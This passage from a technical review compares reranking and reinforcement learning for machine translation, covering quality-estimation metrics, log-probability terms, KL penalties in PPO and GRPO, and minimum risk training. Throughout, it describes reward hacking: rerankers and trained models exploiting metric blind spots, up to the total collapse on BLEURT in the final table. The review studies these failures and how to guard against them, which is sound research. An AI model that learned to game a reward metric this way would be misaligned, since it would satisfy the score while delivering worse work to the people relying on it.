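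- **Small models** for English–German and English–French, trained from scratch on a little over 200,000 sentence pairs each.

The rerankers chose among up to 200 candidates, which the small models generated by beam search and the large models by nucleus sampling. Nucleus sampling draws each token from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold, here 0.6. The baseline was ordinary beam search with a beam size of 5.

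Fernandes and colleagues tuned the weights separately toward BLEU, BLEURT and COMET. How to choose such a target is a problem of its own, which a later section takes up. The results for the large English–German model were:

| System | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 36.01 | 0.7376 | 0.5795 |
| COMET-QE alone | 29.83 | 0.7457 | 0.6012 |
| Combination tuned toward BLEU | 35.34 | 0.7407 | 0.5891 |
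| Combination tuned toward BLEURT | 33.39 | 0.7552 | 0.6217 |
| Combination tuned toward COMET | 34.26 | 0.7546 | 0.6276 |

Reranking with COMET-QE alone raised both learned metrics but lowered BLEU by more than 6 points. To find out which metrics to trust, the researchers had professional translators rate 300 sentences per language pair from 1 to 5. For the large models, expert annotators also provided MQM scores, scaled here so that higher is better. The combination used in these evaluations is the one tuned toward COMET.

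| Direction and system | COMET | Rating, 1–5 | Major errors | Critical errors | MQM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Russian, beam search | 0.536 | 3.62 | 239 | 49 | 79.78 |
| English–Russian, COMET-QE alone | 0.621 | 3.25 | 254 | 80 | 76.25 |
| English–Russian, combination | 0.644 | 3.65 | 141 | 45 | 85.97 |
| English–German, beam search | 0.580 | 4.28 | 139 | 0 | 95.66 |
| English–German, COMET-QE alone | 0.601 | 4.19 | 204 | 0 | 93.47 |
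| English–German, combination | 0.628 | 4.33 | 109 | 0 | 96.20 |

Reranking with COMET-QE alone got higher COMET scores than beam search in both language directions, but lower human ratings. The same happened with the small models, where the human rating fell from 3.92 to 3.63 for English–French but only from 3.68 to 3.67 for English–German. COMET and COMET-QE are similar models, so COMET was unreliable for evaluating translations that COMET-QE had selected.

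The combination beat beam search on every human measure, but the size of the gain is less certain. The large MQM improvement for English–Russian was statistically significant and came mostly from word choice, where errors fell by about half. The same system gained only 0.03 points on the 1–5 scale. The English–German gains with the large model were not significant on either scale. With the small models, ratings rose from 3.68 to 3.90 for English–German and from 3.92 to 4.05 for English–French, and both gains were significant.

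### How much of the gain comes from log-probability

These results don't establish that log-probability is why COMET-QE failed alone but succeeded in the combination, because the combination also added three other QE metrics and used MERT to fit all five weights to a reference-based metric. The paper and its appendices report neither the fitted weights nor a run of the combination without log-probability, so MERT may have given log-probability a large weight or almost none.

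The extra QE metrics could explain the improvement by themselves. A candidate that exploits a blind spot of COMET-QE easily ranks first when COMET-QE is the only metric, but is less likely to if three metrics with different training or architecture also have to score it highly. The metrics would share some blind spots, but probably not all.

BLEU provides weak evidence of how much log-probability influenced the combination's choices. A strong influence should bring those choices closer to beam search outputs and move BLEU back toward the baseline. This happened for English–German, where the combination scored 34.26 and the best single QE metric scored 32.92. For English–Russian, where the experts saw the largest gain, the combination scored 22.42, almost the same as the best single QE metric (22.39) and below beam search (23.86). The English–Russian gain therefore doesn't seem to come simply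 from returning to likelier outputs.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which has no explicit likelihood term, gives another reason for caution. It picks the candidate most similar, on average, to the other candidates. With COMET as the similarity measure, it reached an MQM score of 83.65 for English–Russian, well above the baseline, but the score fell to 94.38 for English–German. Filtering the pool with the tuned combination before applying MBR raised the scores to 86.78 and 95.44. MBR still uses the starting model indirectly, because a candidate has many similar neighbours only if the model often generates similar text. *RMBR* (2022) adds weighted terms for translation quality and model uncertainty to an MBR score, so it has the same additive form as the reranking score here.

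Koneru and colleagues tested something closer to the sum of log-probability and a single QE score. They varied α while reranking finished candidates and found that giving the QE model some weight improved on log-probability alone. This shows that QE adds something to log-probability, but not whether adding log-probability improves on QE alone. Their main result doesn't show that either. Applying the combined score during beam search gave an English–German MetricX score of 2.12 (lower is better), against 2.37 for reranking 25 finished candidates with the QE metric XCOMET-XL. The two systems use different QE models and apply them at different stages, so the gain can't be attributed to log-probability.

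A direct test would rerank the same candidates with a QE metric alone and with that metric plus log-probability, then have people judge the translations each method selects. The experiment would need few resources beyond the human ratings. Without it, the case for log-probability in translation reranking rests mostly on the argument that metrics fail on unlikely outputs, and much less on measured gains.

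### When log-probability misleads

Even with the length bias removed, log-probability can be higher for a worse translation because, as Koneru and colleagues point out, probability is split among different wordings. Suppose a correct translation can continue in two ways, each with probability 0.3, and an error has probability 0.4. The model puts 60% of its probability on correct continuations, yet the error's log-probability is 0.29 nats higher than that of either one. QE scores don't have to add up to 1, so both correct versions can score highly.

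Their example from a real system is the phrase "Department of Homeland Security". The German translation needs a capitalized form of "Innere", but the model split the probability of the correct forms between two tokens, so a wrong lower-case token was more probable than either. None of the 25 beam search candidates contained the right translation, so a reranker could not select it with any weight.

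Log-probability is also a weak predictor of human ratings. Koneru and colleagues compared expert scores for English–German outputs from WMT 2023 with the average log-probability from Tower, a language model specialized for translation. The Pearson correlation was 0.32, and the Spearman correlation, which considers only ranking, was 0.17. The correlations for COMET's QE model were 0.44 and 0.41.

Tower's two figures may differ because log-probability identifies some very bad outputs, which weigh heavily in a Pearson correlation, but hardly orders the ordinary ones. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (Wu, Lei and Monz, 2025) summarizes a 2018 finding by Ott and colleagues that fits this explanation, namely that likelihood and quality have little correlation above a certain likelihood. However, these correlations compare translations of different sentences, while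 a reranker has to compare translations of the same one.

Training can strengthen the link between probability and quality. For each target language, Wu and colleagues collected 16 translations of each of about 2,000 English sentences and scored them with a large version of CometKiwi. They trained the translation model to make its log-probabilities correlate with the scores among the translations of each sentence, and added a loss term to keep the best-scoring translation likely. Afterwards, the model's average log-probability predicted expert ratings about as well as dedicated QE models did, and better than some of them.

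This is useful for estimating quality, but it makes the likelihood less useful for limiting over-optimization of the metric. The trained model has learned to rank outputs as CometKiwi does, presumably including its errors, so adding the model's log-probability to a CometKiwi score partly counts CometKiwi's assessment twice. A developer who wants an independent check should take log p₀ from the model before this training.

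### Discarding unlikely candidates before ranking

If log-probability is better at identifying bad outputs than at ranking good ones, a system can use it only to discard candidates below a threshold, then select the remaining candidate with the highest QE score. In the four-output example, any threshold on log p₀ between −6.91 and −1.20 removes the wrong-language output and leaves the better translation with the highest QE score.

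The threshold doesn't depend on the metric's scale. It also doesn't penalize good translations for being slightly less likely than other candidates, as the weighted sum would. But candidates that pass the threshold are ranked by QE score alone, no matter how much the metric overrates them.

A filter needs the length correction too. To save computation, Cheng and colleagues scored only the likeliest candidates with CometKiwi and kept the highest-scoring one. Filtering by average log-probability found higher-scoring translations than scoring a random subset of the same size, but filtering by summed log-probability did much worse than random. Because the experiment also used CometKiwi to evaluate the results, it can't show whether filtering removes translations that CometKiwi overrates.

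Many systems already apply a threshold to individual tokens when they sample. Epsilon sampling excludes every token with a probability below a limit, such as the 0.02 that Cheng and colleagues used. If the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to the token that would begin a sentence in the wrong language, that sentence never enters the pool. But the limit only weakly constrains the probability of a whole output. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.03 each would all pass, even though their total log-probability is about −70 nats.

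Fernandes and colleagues found that with unrestricted sampling, all their rerankers did much worse than beam search in most cases, while nucleus sampling made them competitive or better. Label smoothing was part of the cause, since unrestricted sampling clearly improved for a small model trained without it, though it still did not catch up.

### What recent rerankers use

Research papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly rank by QE alone, though Koneru and colleagues are an exception. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines QE reranking as choosing the candidate with the highest QE score, with no likelihood term. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to whole documents. Chen and colleagues say that nearly all the top systems in recent WMT competitions used reranking, either to produce their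 translations or to build training data. This includes rerankers of every kind, so it doesn't show how many of those systems used log-probability.

One reason to rank by QE alone is that metrics have improved. In *Don't Rank, Combine! Combining Machine Translation Hypotheses Using Quality Estimation*, Vernikos and Popescu-Belis (2024) recount that early QE reranking gave worse translations than beam search, especially because the metrics overlooked hallucinations (content with no basis in the source). Newer metrics reversed the result. In their English–German test with the model ALMA-7B, choosing among five samples by CometKiwi gave a BLEURT score of 75.53, against 74.78 for beam search. However, choosing among only five candidates gives little opportunity to exploit a metric's errors.

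Mrozinski and colleagues reranked up to 32 candidates, and the outcome depended on the metric. With ALMA-7B, reranking by CometKiwi raised the COMET score from 72.62 to 77.71. Reranking by EAPrompt, which has a large language model list the errors in a translation, lowered it to 71.30. One flaw was that EAPrompt could count a single major error in a nonsensical translation but several in a flawed, readable one. It also produced many ties, which the researchers broke at random. Even a tiny likelihood weight would break them in favour of the likelier candidate, without extra computation.

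Chen and colleagues tested pools of 512. They compared ranking the full pool by CometKiwi with a method that generates candidates in batches and stops once the best score has settled. For Hy-MT2, the strongest of their three translation models, the fastest setting gave these results on the WMT 2024 test set:

| Pool | CometKiwi | chrF++ | xCOMET | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 candidates | 0.8366 | 47.67 | 0.8801 | −2.37 |
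| Stopped early | 0.8290 | 48.77 | 0.8814 | −2.03 |

The full pool scored better only on CometKiwi, the metric used for selection. It scored worse on chrF++, which compares characters and words with a reference, and on GEMBA, a language-model judge for which scores closer to zero are better. The difference on xCOMET, another learned metric, was negligible. For the weaker Qwen3-8B, the extra candidates in the full pool also lowered chrF++ but improved xCOMET and GEMBA. Chen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and their selection rule did not penalize those tokens.

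## The KL penalty in reinforcement learning on metric rewards

Reranking leaves the translation model unchanged and improves its output through extra computation on every sentence. Reinforcement learning moves most of that computation into training, by adjusting the model until it writes high-scoring translations on its own. Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) timed both approaches for English–German in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*. Reinforcement learning took a one-time 288 minutes, and the resulting model translated the 2,999 test sentences in 5 minutes. Reranking 100 candidates per sentence took 183 minutes for the same test set.

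### One training step

Each step works on a batch of source sentences:

1. The model in training, p, writes one or more translations of each sentence, usually by sampling.
2. The metric scores each translation. This score is the reward r.
3. A frozen copy of the starting model computes log p₀ for the same translations.
4. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the translation did than expected.
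5. It updates p so that translations with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The KL penalty enters either at step 4, as a deduction from the reward, or at step 5, as a separate term in the loss. The deduction follows from differentiating the objective J from the earlier section on the formula:

∇J(p) = average over y from p of [(r(x, y) − β log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))) · ∇ log p(y | x)]

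Here ∇ log p(y | x) is the change in the model's weights that makes y more likely. Differentiating the penalty also produces a term −β ∇ log p, but that term averages to zero because the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting β log(p/p₀) from each metric score therefore gives the correct gradient. This lowers the score of a translation that has become more likely than it was under p₀ and raises the score of one that has become less likely.

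### PPO charges for each token

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually spreads the deduction over the tokens. Token t receives

−β · [log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_t₋₁) − log p₀(y_t | x, y₁ … y_t₋₁)]

and the last token also receives the metric score. Suppose a four-token translation scores 0.86, and the two models agree on every token except the third, which has probability 0.5 under p and 0.05 under p₀. The difference is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. At β = 0.05 the third token receives −0.115, the fourth receives 0.86, and the total is 0.745.

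PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict how much reward is still to come after each partial translation. A token's advantage compares the reward that actually followed with that prediction. The deduction in the example counts against the third token and the two before it, but not the fourth. A single deduction for the whole translation would not identify which token was unusual.

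### GRPO adds a separate loss term

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has no value function. It samples a group of translations for the same source sentence and takes the group's average reward as the expectation:

advantage of translation i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The KL penalty stays out of the reward. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, write the objective in its usual form, which subtracts β times this estimate of the divergence:

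p₀/p − log(p₀/p) − 1

The two-output example from the first section shows how the KL penalty behaves. The starting model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, and the trained model gives each 0.5.

| Sampled output | log(p/p₀) | p₀/p − log(p₀/p) − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.59 | 0.21 |
| B | 1.61 | 0.81 |
| Average over p | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The estimates in both columns average to the true KL divergence, because p₀/p averages to 1 over samples from p and the two extra terms in the GRPO estimate therefore cancel. The GRPO estimate is never negative and varies less here, so it gives a steadier value from a small group of samples. But it can be far too high when p gives an output a much lower probability than p₀ does. If p₀/p is 100, one sample of that output contributes 94 nats.

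A good estimate of the divergence can still have the wrong gradient. If the software draws samples and then differentiates the estimate directly, each sample contributes (1 − p₀/p) · ∇ log p. The ∇ log p term averages to zero over p, leaving the gradient of KL(p₀ ‖ p). This is the forward KL, which averages over the starting model's outputs instead of the trained model's.

The forward KL is a poor brake on rare, overrated outputs. It charges for taking probability away from translations that p₀ likes, and hardly at all for where that probability goes. Maximizing the average of r minus β · KL(p₀ ‖ p) gives

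p(y | x) = β · p₀(y | x) / (λ − r(x, y))

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the four outputs in the earlier example, at β = 0.05, the two versions give:

| Output | Reverse KL (p\*) | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate translation | 32.9% | 16.7% |
| Better translation | 65.5% | 16.7% |
| Wrong language | 1.3% | 63.8% |
| Poor translation | 0.2% | 2.8% |

This calculation treats each output as a single choice, but real systems usually apply the term to each token. The per-token term has the same weakness, because as a token becomes less likely under p₀, log(p/p₀) grows without limit while the factor 1 − p₀/p never exceeds 1. A developer who wants the reverse KL's protection can put the log ratio into the reward, as PPO does.

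### Clipping limits each step, not the total distance

PPO and GRPO both have a second safeguard that is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. They compare p with p_old, the model that generated the current batch, and use

min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage), where ratio = p / p_old

At ε = 0.2, the value Feng and colleagues used, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage stops improving the objective once that probability is 20% above what it was when the batch was generated. The next batch comes from the updated model, and the limit is then measured from that model's probabilities. A token whose probability rises 20% per batch can therefore go from 0.001 to above 0.5 in 35 batches without exceeding the limit. A penalty toward p₀ would be ln 500, or 6.2 nats, when the token's probability reached 0.5, however many batches that took.

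Clipping is also a soft limit. It removes the incentive to move a token's probability past the bound, but updates driven by other tokens can still move it there.

### Fixed and adaptive β

The simplest choice is to keep β constant throughout training. The alternative is to set a target for the KL divergence and adjust β to reach it. A common rule, from early work on training language models with human preferences, is

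new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e), where e = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

With a target of 6 nats and a measured divergence of 9, e is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. Doubling β at this rate takes 35 adjustments, which may be too slow if training suddenly starts to exploit a flaw in the metric.

The adaptive version approximates the fixed KL budget described earlier, so its target doesn't depend on the metric's scale either. But it also lowers β whenever the divergence is below the target, and keeps lowering it until the divergence reaches the target. This pushes a model that has already made its useful changes to make others. The target is also an average, and an average of 1 nat can come from 1% of sentences with a divergence of 100 nats each.

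### Choosing and refreshing the starting model

Developers usually use the model that reinforcement learning starts from as p₀, most often after supervised fine-tuning on good translations. The penalty preserves this model's faults as well as its strengths.

An appendix to *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison of two starting points for reinforcement learning. Both runs trained Qwen3 4B, a small language model, to translate, with the learned metric xCOMET-XL as reward and a KL coefficient of 0.04. One run started from the original model and the other from a version fine-tuned on reference translations. Lower MetricX and GEMBA scores are better here.

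| Model | xCOMET | MetricX | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.88 | 12.37 | 22.81 |
| Fine-tuned only | 31.37 | 12.22 | 21.14 |
| Reinforcement learning from the original | 35.33 | 11.39 | 20.01 |
| Reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model | 36.12 | 10.95 | 19.05 |

The fine-tuned model was the better starting point, even though its xCOMET score was lower. Better initial weights would produce this result even without the penalty, so the comparison supports fine-tuning first but provides little evidence about the penalty.

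Some recipes refresh p₀ during training by replacing it with the current model. This makes room for further improvement, and it also lets the total divergence grow. If each round reaches its optimum, the first round gives a distribution proportional to p₀ · exp(r/β), the second multiplies that by exp(r/β) again, and after K rounds the result is

p₀ · exp(K · r/β), rescaled to add up to 1

If p₀ is replaced with the latest model after each round, K rounds at β have the same optimum as a single run at β/K. Five rounds at β = 0.05 are therefore equivalent to one run at β = 0.01, where the model in the four-output example produces the wrong language 96% of the time. A developer who refreshes p₀ should also keep the original model and measure the divergence from it.

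### What β costs in metric points

Two papers that both report β = 0.04 may have used penalties of very different strength, partly because metrics have different scales. COMET scores run roughly from 0 to 1. MetricX scores run from 0 (best) to 25 (worst), so their sign is reversed to give a reward from −25 to 0. At β = 0.04, each nat of KL divergence lowers the reward by 0.04, which is 4% of COMET's range but only 0.16% of MetricX's.

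A metric's range is only a rough guide for converting β between metrics, since translations of realistic quality use a small part of it. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives MetricX and COMET scores for three sizes of an open translation model before and after training. For the largest, MetricX improved by 0.95 points and COMET by 0.013 on its 0-to-1 scale, a ratio of 73. For the smaller two, the ratios were 66 and 57. At those ratios, a β of 0.04 for COMET corresponds to between 2.3 and 2.9 for MetricX. The true figure may be lower, because MetricX was one of the rewards and could have improved more as a result.

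Rewards for individual tokens can be on another scale. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used xCOMET to mark errors in each translation. In their best-performing setup, a correct token received 8 points, and tokens in minor, major and critical errors received 4, 2 and 1. Turning one token from a major error into a correct one gains 6 points, which would offset the penalty for 120 nats of KL divergence at β = 0.05.

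GRPO introduces a further difference by dividing the rewards, but not the penalty, by the group's standard deviation σ. For each source sentence, it therefore maximizes the average of r/σ minus β · KL. Multiplying through by σ shows the price in metric points:

average of r − (β · σ) · KL

When the four outputs are sampled from the starting model, their metric scores have a standard deviation (σ) of 0.093, so β = 0.04 amounts to a penalty of 0.0037 metric points per nat. This is well below 0.01, a penalty at which the wrong-language output already dominated. The penalty also changes during training. By the time the model reaches the distribution that is optimal for a penalty of 0.05, σ has fallen to 0.033, and the same β amounts to only 0.0013 points per nat.

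The strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward also varies between sentences. When the sampled translations of an easy sentence are about equally good, σ is tiny, and dividing by it in GRPO inflates trivial score differences, just as standardizing within each pool does in reranking. The penalty is therefore relatively weakest on the sentences where optimizing the metric can help least.

Whether this applies depends on where the penalty is placed, in the reward or in the loss. Lyu and colleagues subtract theirs from the reward. If an algorithm then divides the total by σ, it scales the score and the penalty together, so the penalty stays at 0.04 points per nat. For the four outputs, moving the same β from the reward to a GRPO loss makes the penalty about eleven times weaker at the start of training. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* describes normalizing advantages over the whole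 batch. A separate KL term would then have the same weight relative to the score for every sentence in a batch, though that weight could still change from one batch to the next.

Readers can roughly check a reported β even when the paper doesn't give the divergence. A trained model beats p₀ on the objective J only if its gain in average score exceeds the penalty per nat times the KL. Lyu and colleagues' translation model gained 2.45 xCOMET points out of 100 when trained from the original Qwen3 4B, or 0.0245 on the 0-to-1 scale. With a penalty of 0.04 per nat on that scale, its KL from the original model could have been at most about 0.6 nats per output. If the penalty was instead a separate loss term and σ was around 0.1, the limit would be about 6 nats. Both figures are approximate because the test used a larger version of xCOMET than the reward did, and the appendix doesn't specify which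 form of penalty this model had.

### Systems trained on metric rewards

| System | Trained model | Reward | Algorithm | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramos and colleagues, 2023 | T5-Large | BLEU, COMET or COMET-QE | PPO | Not stated in the main text |
| Feng and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | BLEU, COMETKiwi or their sum, plus a format reward | GRPO | 0 |
| *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, 2026 | Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B | MetricX-24-QE and four others | Not named in the main text | Not stated in the main text |
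| Ramos and colleagues, 2026 | NLLB, Tower and Gemma 2 | xCOMET or BLEU, per sentence or per token | PPO | Not reported |
| Lyu and colleagues, 2026, source rewriter | Qwen3 4B | Gain in xCOMET-XL | DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 0.04, inside the reward |
| Lyu and colleagues, 2026, translation model | Qwen3 4B | xCOMET-XL | DAPO | 0.04, form not stated |

The 2023 experiments set training against reranking with the same metric, starting from the same fine-tuned English–German model:

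| System | COMET-QE | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 42.0 | 85.5 | 75.9 | 35.45 |
| Trained on COMET-QE | 44.7 | 86.7 | 75.9 | 35.96 |
| Reranked by COMET-QE | 53.8 | 87.1 | 75.9 | 31.46 |

Training achieved less than a quarter of reranking's gain on the target metric, but it avoided reranking's 4-point loss in BLEU. English–French showed the same pattern: reranking lost 5.6 BLEU points and training gained slightly. The most likely explanation is that training moved the model only a short way from its starting point. A KL penalty, clipping or a short run could each have kept it close, and the results don't distinguish between them. The model also generated its training outputs by beam search, because sampled translations tended to be worse. An average of log(p/p₀) over beam search outputs is not the KL divergence, so even a published β would be hard to compare with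 others.

In the token-level work from 2026, two professional translators scored outputs for 200 English–German segments from WMT 2018 on a 0–100 scale. Supervised fine-tuning averaged 64.5 with one translator and 54.2 with the other. Sentence-level xCOMET training raised these averages to 66.8 and 57.6, and token-level training raised them to 66.9 and 56.1. The translators were split between the two methods, although the automatic metrics had scored token-level training clearly higher. On the longer WMT 2024 segments, the translators preferred token-level training by 2.3 points.

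In those experiments, token-level training on xCOMET for English–French raised BLEU from 45.6 to 46.6 but lowered chrF, the character-matching metric, from 67.6 to 60.1. This drop is a warning sign that remains unexplained. Ramos and colleagues attribute it to translations that are worded differently from the reference, and they show that translators liked such outputs. But the translators rated English–German, where average chrF went up. PPO's safeguards didn't prevent the drop, and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without clipping, ended at almost the same chrF, 60.6.

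Feng and colleagues trained with β = 0 and did not see the kind of collapse that He and colleagues did. Their models write out some reasoning before the translation, and the starting models were general language models with no translation training of their own, so there was much to gain. The 3-billion-parameter model's results for English–Chinese depended heavily on the reward:

| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | xCOMET |
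|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.90 | 52.05 | 67.13 |
| BLEU | 33.70 | 60.58 | 65.67 |
| COMETKiwi | 24.32 | 69.75 | 76.92 |
| Both | 36.27 | 65.05 | 72.10 |

Training on BLEU lowered xCOMET here. The effect was larger for the 7-billion-parameter model translating from Chinese to English, where BLEU rose from 18.2 to 23.6 while COMETKiwi fell from 68.3 to 65.4 and xCOMET from 85.0 to 82.1. This is what overoptimization looks like when the target is a word-matching metric and learned metrics are the check. For English–Chinese, adding the two rewards avoided the loss in xCOMET without a KL term.

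In their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues applied the penalty to a model that rewrites source text so that a separate, unchanged translation model can translate it better. The reward is the improvement in xCOMET-XL, which compares the new translation with the original source and a human reference, so the rewriter can't gain by changing the meaning to something easier to translate. With Gemma 3 27B as the translation model, xCOMET rose from 49.22 to 50.04 and GEMBA improved from 8.73 to 7.36. GEMBA uses a language model as a judge and works quite differently from the reward metric, so the improvement on both is reassuring, though no people rated the translations.

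An additional test suggests that the reward could bring little further improvement. For each sentence, the researchers used xCOMET-XL without a reference to choose between the translation of the original source and that of the rewritten source. This raised xCOMET again, to 50.66, but left GEMBA practically unchanged at 7.34. With Qwen3 30B as the translation model, xCOMET rose from 42.21 to 43.00 and GEMBA got slightly worse.

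The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* has the widest human evaluation, with professional translators marking errors in ten language pairs. The 27-billion-parameter model had lower error scores than Gemma 3 in seven pairs, with the largest relative gain for English–Marathi (from 4.7 to 3.1). The two models were level in the two pairs with German as the target. For Japanese–English, the error score rose from 11.6 to 13.4, mostly because of mistranslated names. In a separate test, MetricX scores improved in all 55 pairs, including a fall from 1.63 to 1.19 for English–German, where the human scores showed no gain. The comparison is with Gemma 3 before supervised fine-tuning, so the effects of reinforcement learning can't be separated from those of fine-tuning.

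### Keeping or dropping the penalty

Dropping the KL penalty saves memory and time because training no longer needs a second copy of the model or a second calculation of every token's probability. It also leaves the model more room to improve. This matters most when the starting model is a poor translator, because the penalty would discourage the trained model from moving away from the starting model's mistakes.

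Feng and colleagues give a more specific reason, having observed that the penalty tended to restrict how much response lengths could vary. This is unsurprising for a model that reasons before it translates, because the divergence adds up over the reasoning as well as the translation. Three hundred tokens of reasoning at 0.02 nats each add 6 nats before the translation begins. Applying the penalty only to the translation tokens would exclude those 6 nats and still discourage strange translations.

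Lyu and colleagues add a KL penalty to DAPO, which originally had none, to stop the model from producing nonsensical text that exploits the metric. Their coefficient of 0.04, learning rate, and 64 samples per prompt all match the settings Shao and colleagues used when they introduced GRPO for mathematics, so the coefficient may be inherited rather than chosen for xCOMET.

There is little direct evidence about translation quality to support either position. Feng and colleagues' observation comes from their own training runs but concerns response length. Lyu and colleagues expect the KL penalty to offer protection, but their main experiments all use the same coefficient, so those experiments don't test its effect. Ramos and colleagues (2026) credit PPO's better scores partly to "KL divergence control", based on a comparison with REINFORCE. With token-level rewards, PPO scored 92.17 on xCOMET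 and REINFORCE scored 91.77. The two algorithms also differ in clipping and in how they estimate advantages, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the KL term.

He and colleagues found that training toward a metric without a penalty can fail badly, although one of their two models did not collapse. Even at β = 0, the number and size of the updates limit how far a model moves from its starting point. Feng and colleagues made a single pass over 13,130 examples at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Their good results show that a model can improve without a penalty in a run of that size, but a run ten times as long could still fail because the model would have far more opportunity to find translations that the metric overrates.

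## Likelihood terms in minimum risk and preference training

A KL penalty needs a second model in memory and keeps the trained model close to the starting model, including its mistakes. An older safeguard avoids both problems by keeping the ordinary training loss, which raises the probability the model assigns to human translations, and adding the metric objective to it.

### Google's mixed objective

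Google's 2016 neural translation system worked this way. After ordinary training had converged, the developers went on to maximize

average of r(x, y) + 0.017 · log p(human translation | x)

The reward r was GLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many word sequences an output shares with the human translation. Google designed it because BLEU works poorly on single sentences. Google added the likelihood term to stabilize training.

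The weight of 0.017 is large enough to matter because it multiplies a log-probability summed over a whole sentence. If the model's probability for each token of a 30-token human translation falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the log-probability falls by 30 × ln 1.25 = 6.7 nats. This lowers the objective as much as a 0.11 drop in GLEU would, which is a large amount on a scale from 0 to 1.

The mixture trained without trouble, but the gains were small. BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English–French and slipped from 24.67 to 24.60 for English–German. Google then combined eight models and had people rate 500 English–French translations from 0 to 6. Metric training raised the combined system's BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, while its human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. Google left this step out of its experiments on production data.

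### Minimum risk training

Minimum risk training, which Shen and colleagues brought to neural translation in 2016, replaces the average over all possible outputs with an average over a short list of candidates:

risk = sum over candidates y of p̃(y | x) · loss(y)

p̃(y | x) = p(y | x) / total probability of the candidates

The loss can be the negative of any metric score. Suppose three candidates have probabilities 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 and metric scores 0.80, 0.86 and 0.60. Their shares of the total probability are 60%, 30% and 10%, so the weighted average score is 0.798. Training raises the probabilities of the first two candidates, which score above this average, and lowers the probability of the third.

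If the three probabilities were 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001, the risk would be the same. The objective depends on the candidates' probabilities only relative to one another, so it does not keep either the list as a whole or the human translation likely. An added likelihood loss addresses this.

### How the likelihood loss differs from a KL penalty

A KL penalty compares the model's outputs with the starting model and works on any source text. The likelihood loss uses only the human translation of each training sentence, so it can correct the starting model's faults. However, it needs translated text and also teaches the model any faults in the human translations.

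The likelihood loss also does less to discourage rare outputs that the metric overrates. Averaged over the data, it equals a forward KL divergence plus a constant, with human translations in place of the starting model's outputs, so it shares the weakness of the forward KL described in the previous section.

In the four-output example, suppose the human translation is the output labelled "better", which scores 0.86, and the developer maximizes the average score plus w · log p(human translation). At the optimum, the human translation has a probability of w / (0.95 − 0.86), and the rest goes to the wrong-language output, which has the highest score, 0.95. At w = 0.05, that is 56% for the human translation and 44% for the wrong-language output, whereas a KL penalty with β = 0.05 held the wrong-language output to 1.3%. At Google's weight of 0.017, the wrong-language output would get 81%. At w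 = 0.09 and above, the model produces only the human translation.

Real networks should do better than this, because a model that learns to keep the human translation of one sentence likely will tend to write in the right language for other sentences. The likelihood loss is also well suited to preventing a total collapse, since it grows without limit as the human translation's probability approaches zero.

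### Training on BLEURT alone

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, optimized BLEURT with neither a likelihood loss nor a KL penalty. To save memory, they used a simpler loss than minimum risk. For each sentence they generated ten candidates by beam search, picked the ones with the highest and lowest BLEURT scores, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one by a margin proportional to the difference in scores.

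| Direction | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 0.167 | 0.195 | 30.21 | 28.94 |
| Romanian–English | 0.069 | 0.077 | 34.11 | 34.17 |
| Russian–English | 0.086 | 0.155 | 34.20 | 33.07 |
| Japanese–English | 0.154 | 0.202 | 28.81 | 20.75 |

Training on BLEURT lowered the Japanese–English BLEU score by 8 points, but crowd workers judged the translations to be nearly as good in adequacy (whether the meaning is right) as before. They compared translations from before and after training, usually by checking them against a reference. The BLEURT-trained model won 26% of the adequacy comparisons and lost 29%. Its outputs differed from the original model's by 12 tokens on average, so much of the lost BLEU probably came from rewording.

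The evidence for an improvement is weak too. Across the three directions that people judged, the trained model won 24% of comparisons on adequacy and lost 22%, and was level on fluency. Shu and colleagues conclude that it covered the source more completely, with 23% wins and 17% losses. But with 50 comparisons per direction, that is roughly 34 wins and 26 losses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

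### Universal translations

Two years later, the same metric produced a real collapse. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, applied minimum risk training to a small translation model with one metric at a time, using 12 beam search candidates per sentence. They kept the checkpoint with the highest score on the metric in training. For English–German, the scores changed by these percentages relative to the model before metric training:

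| Metric in training | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | −14.8% | −3.0% | +1.7% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15.0% | −435% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% |

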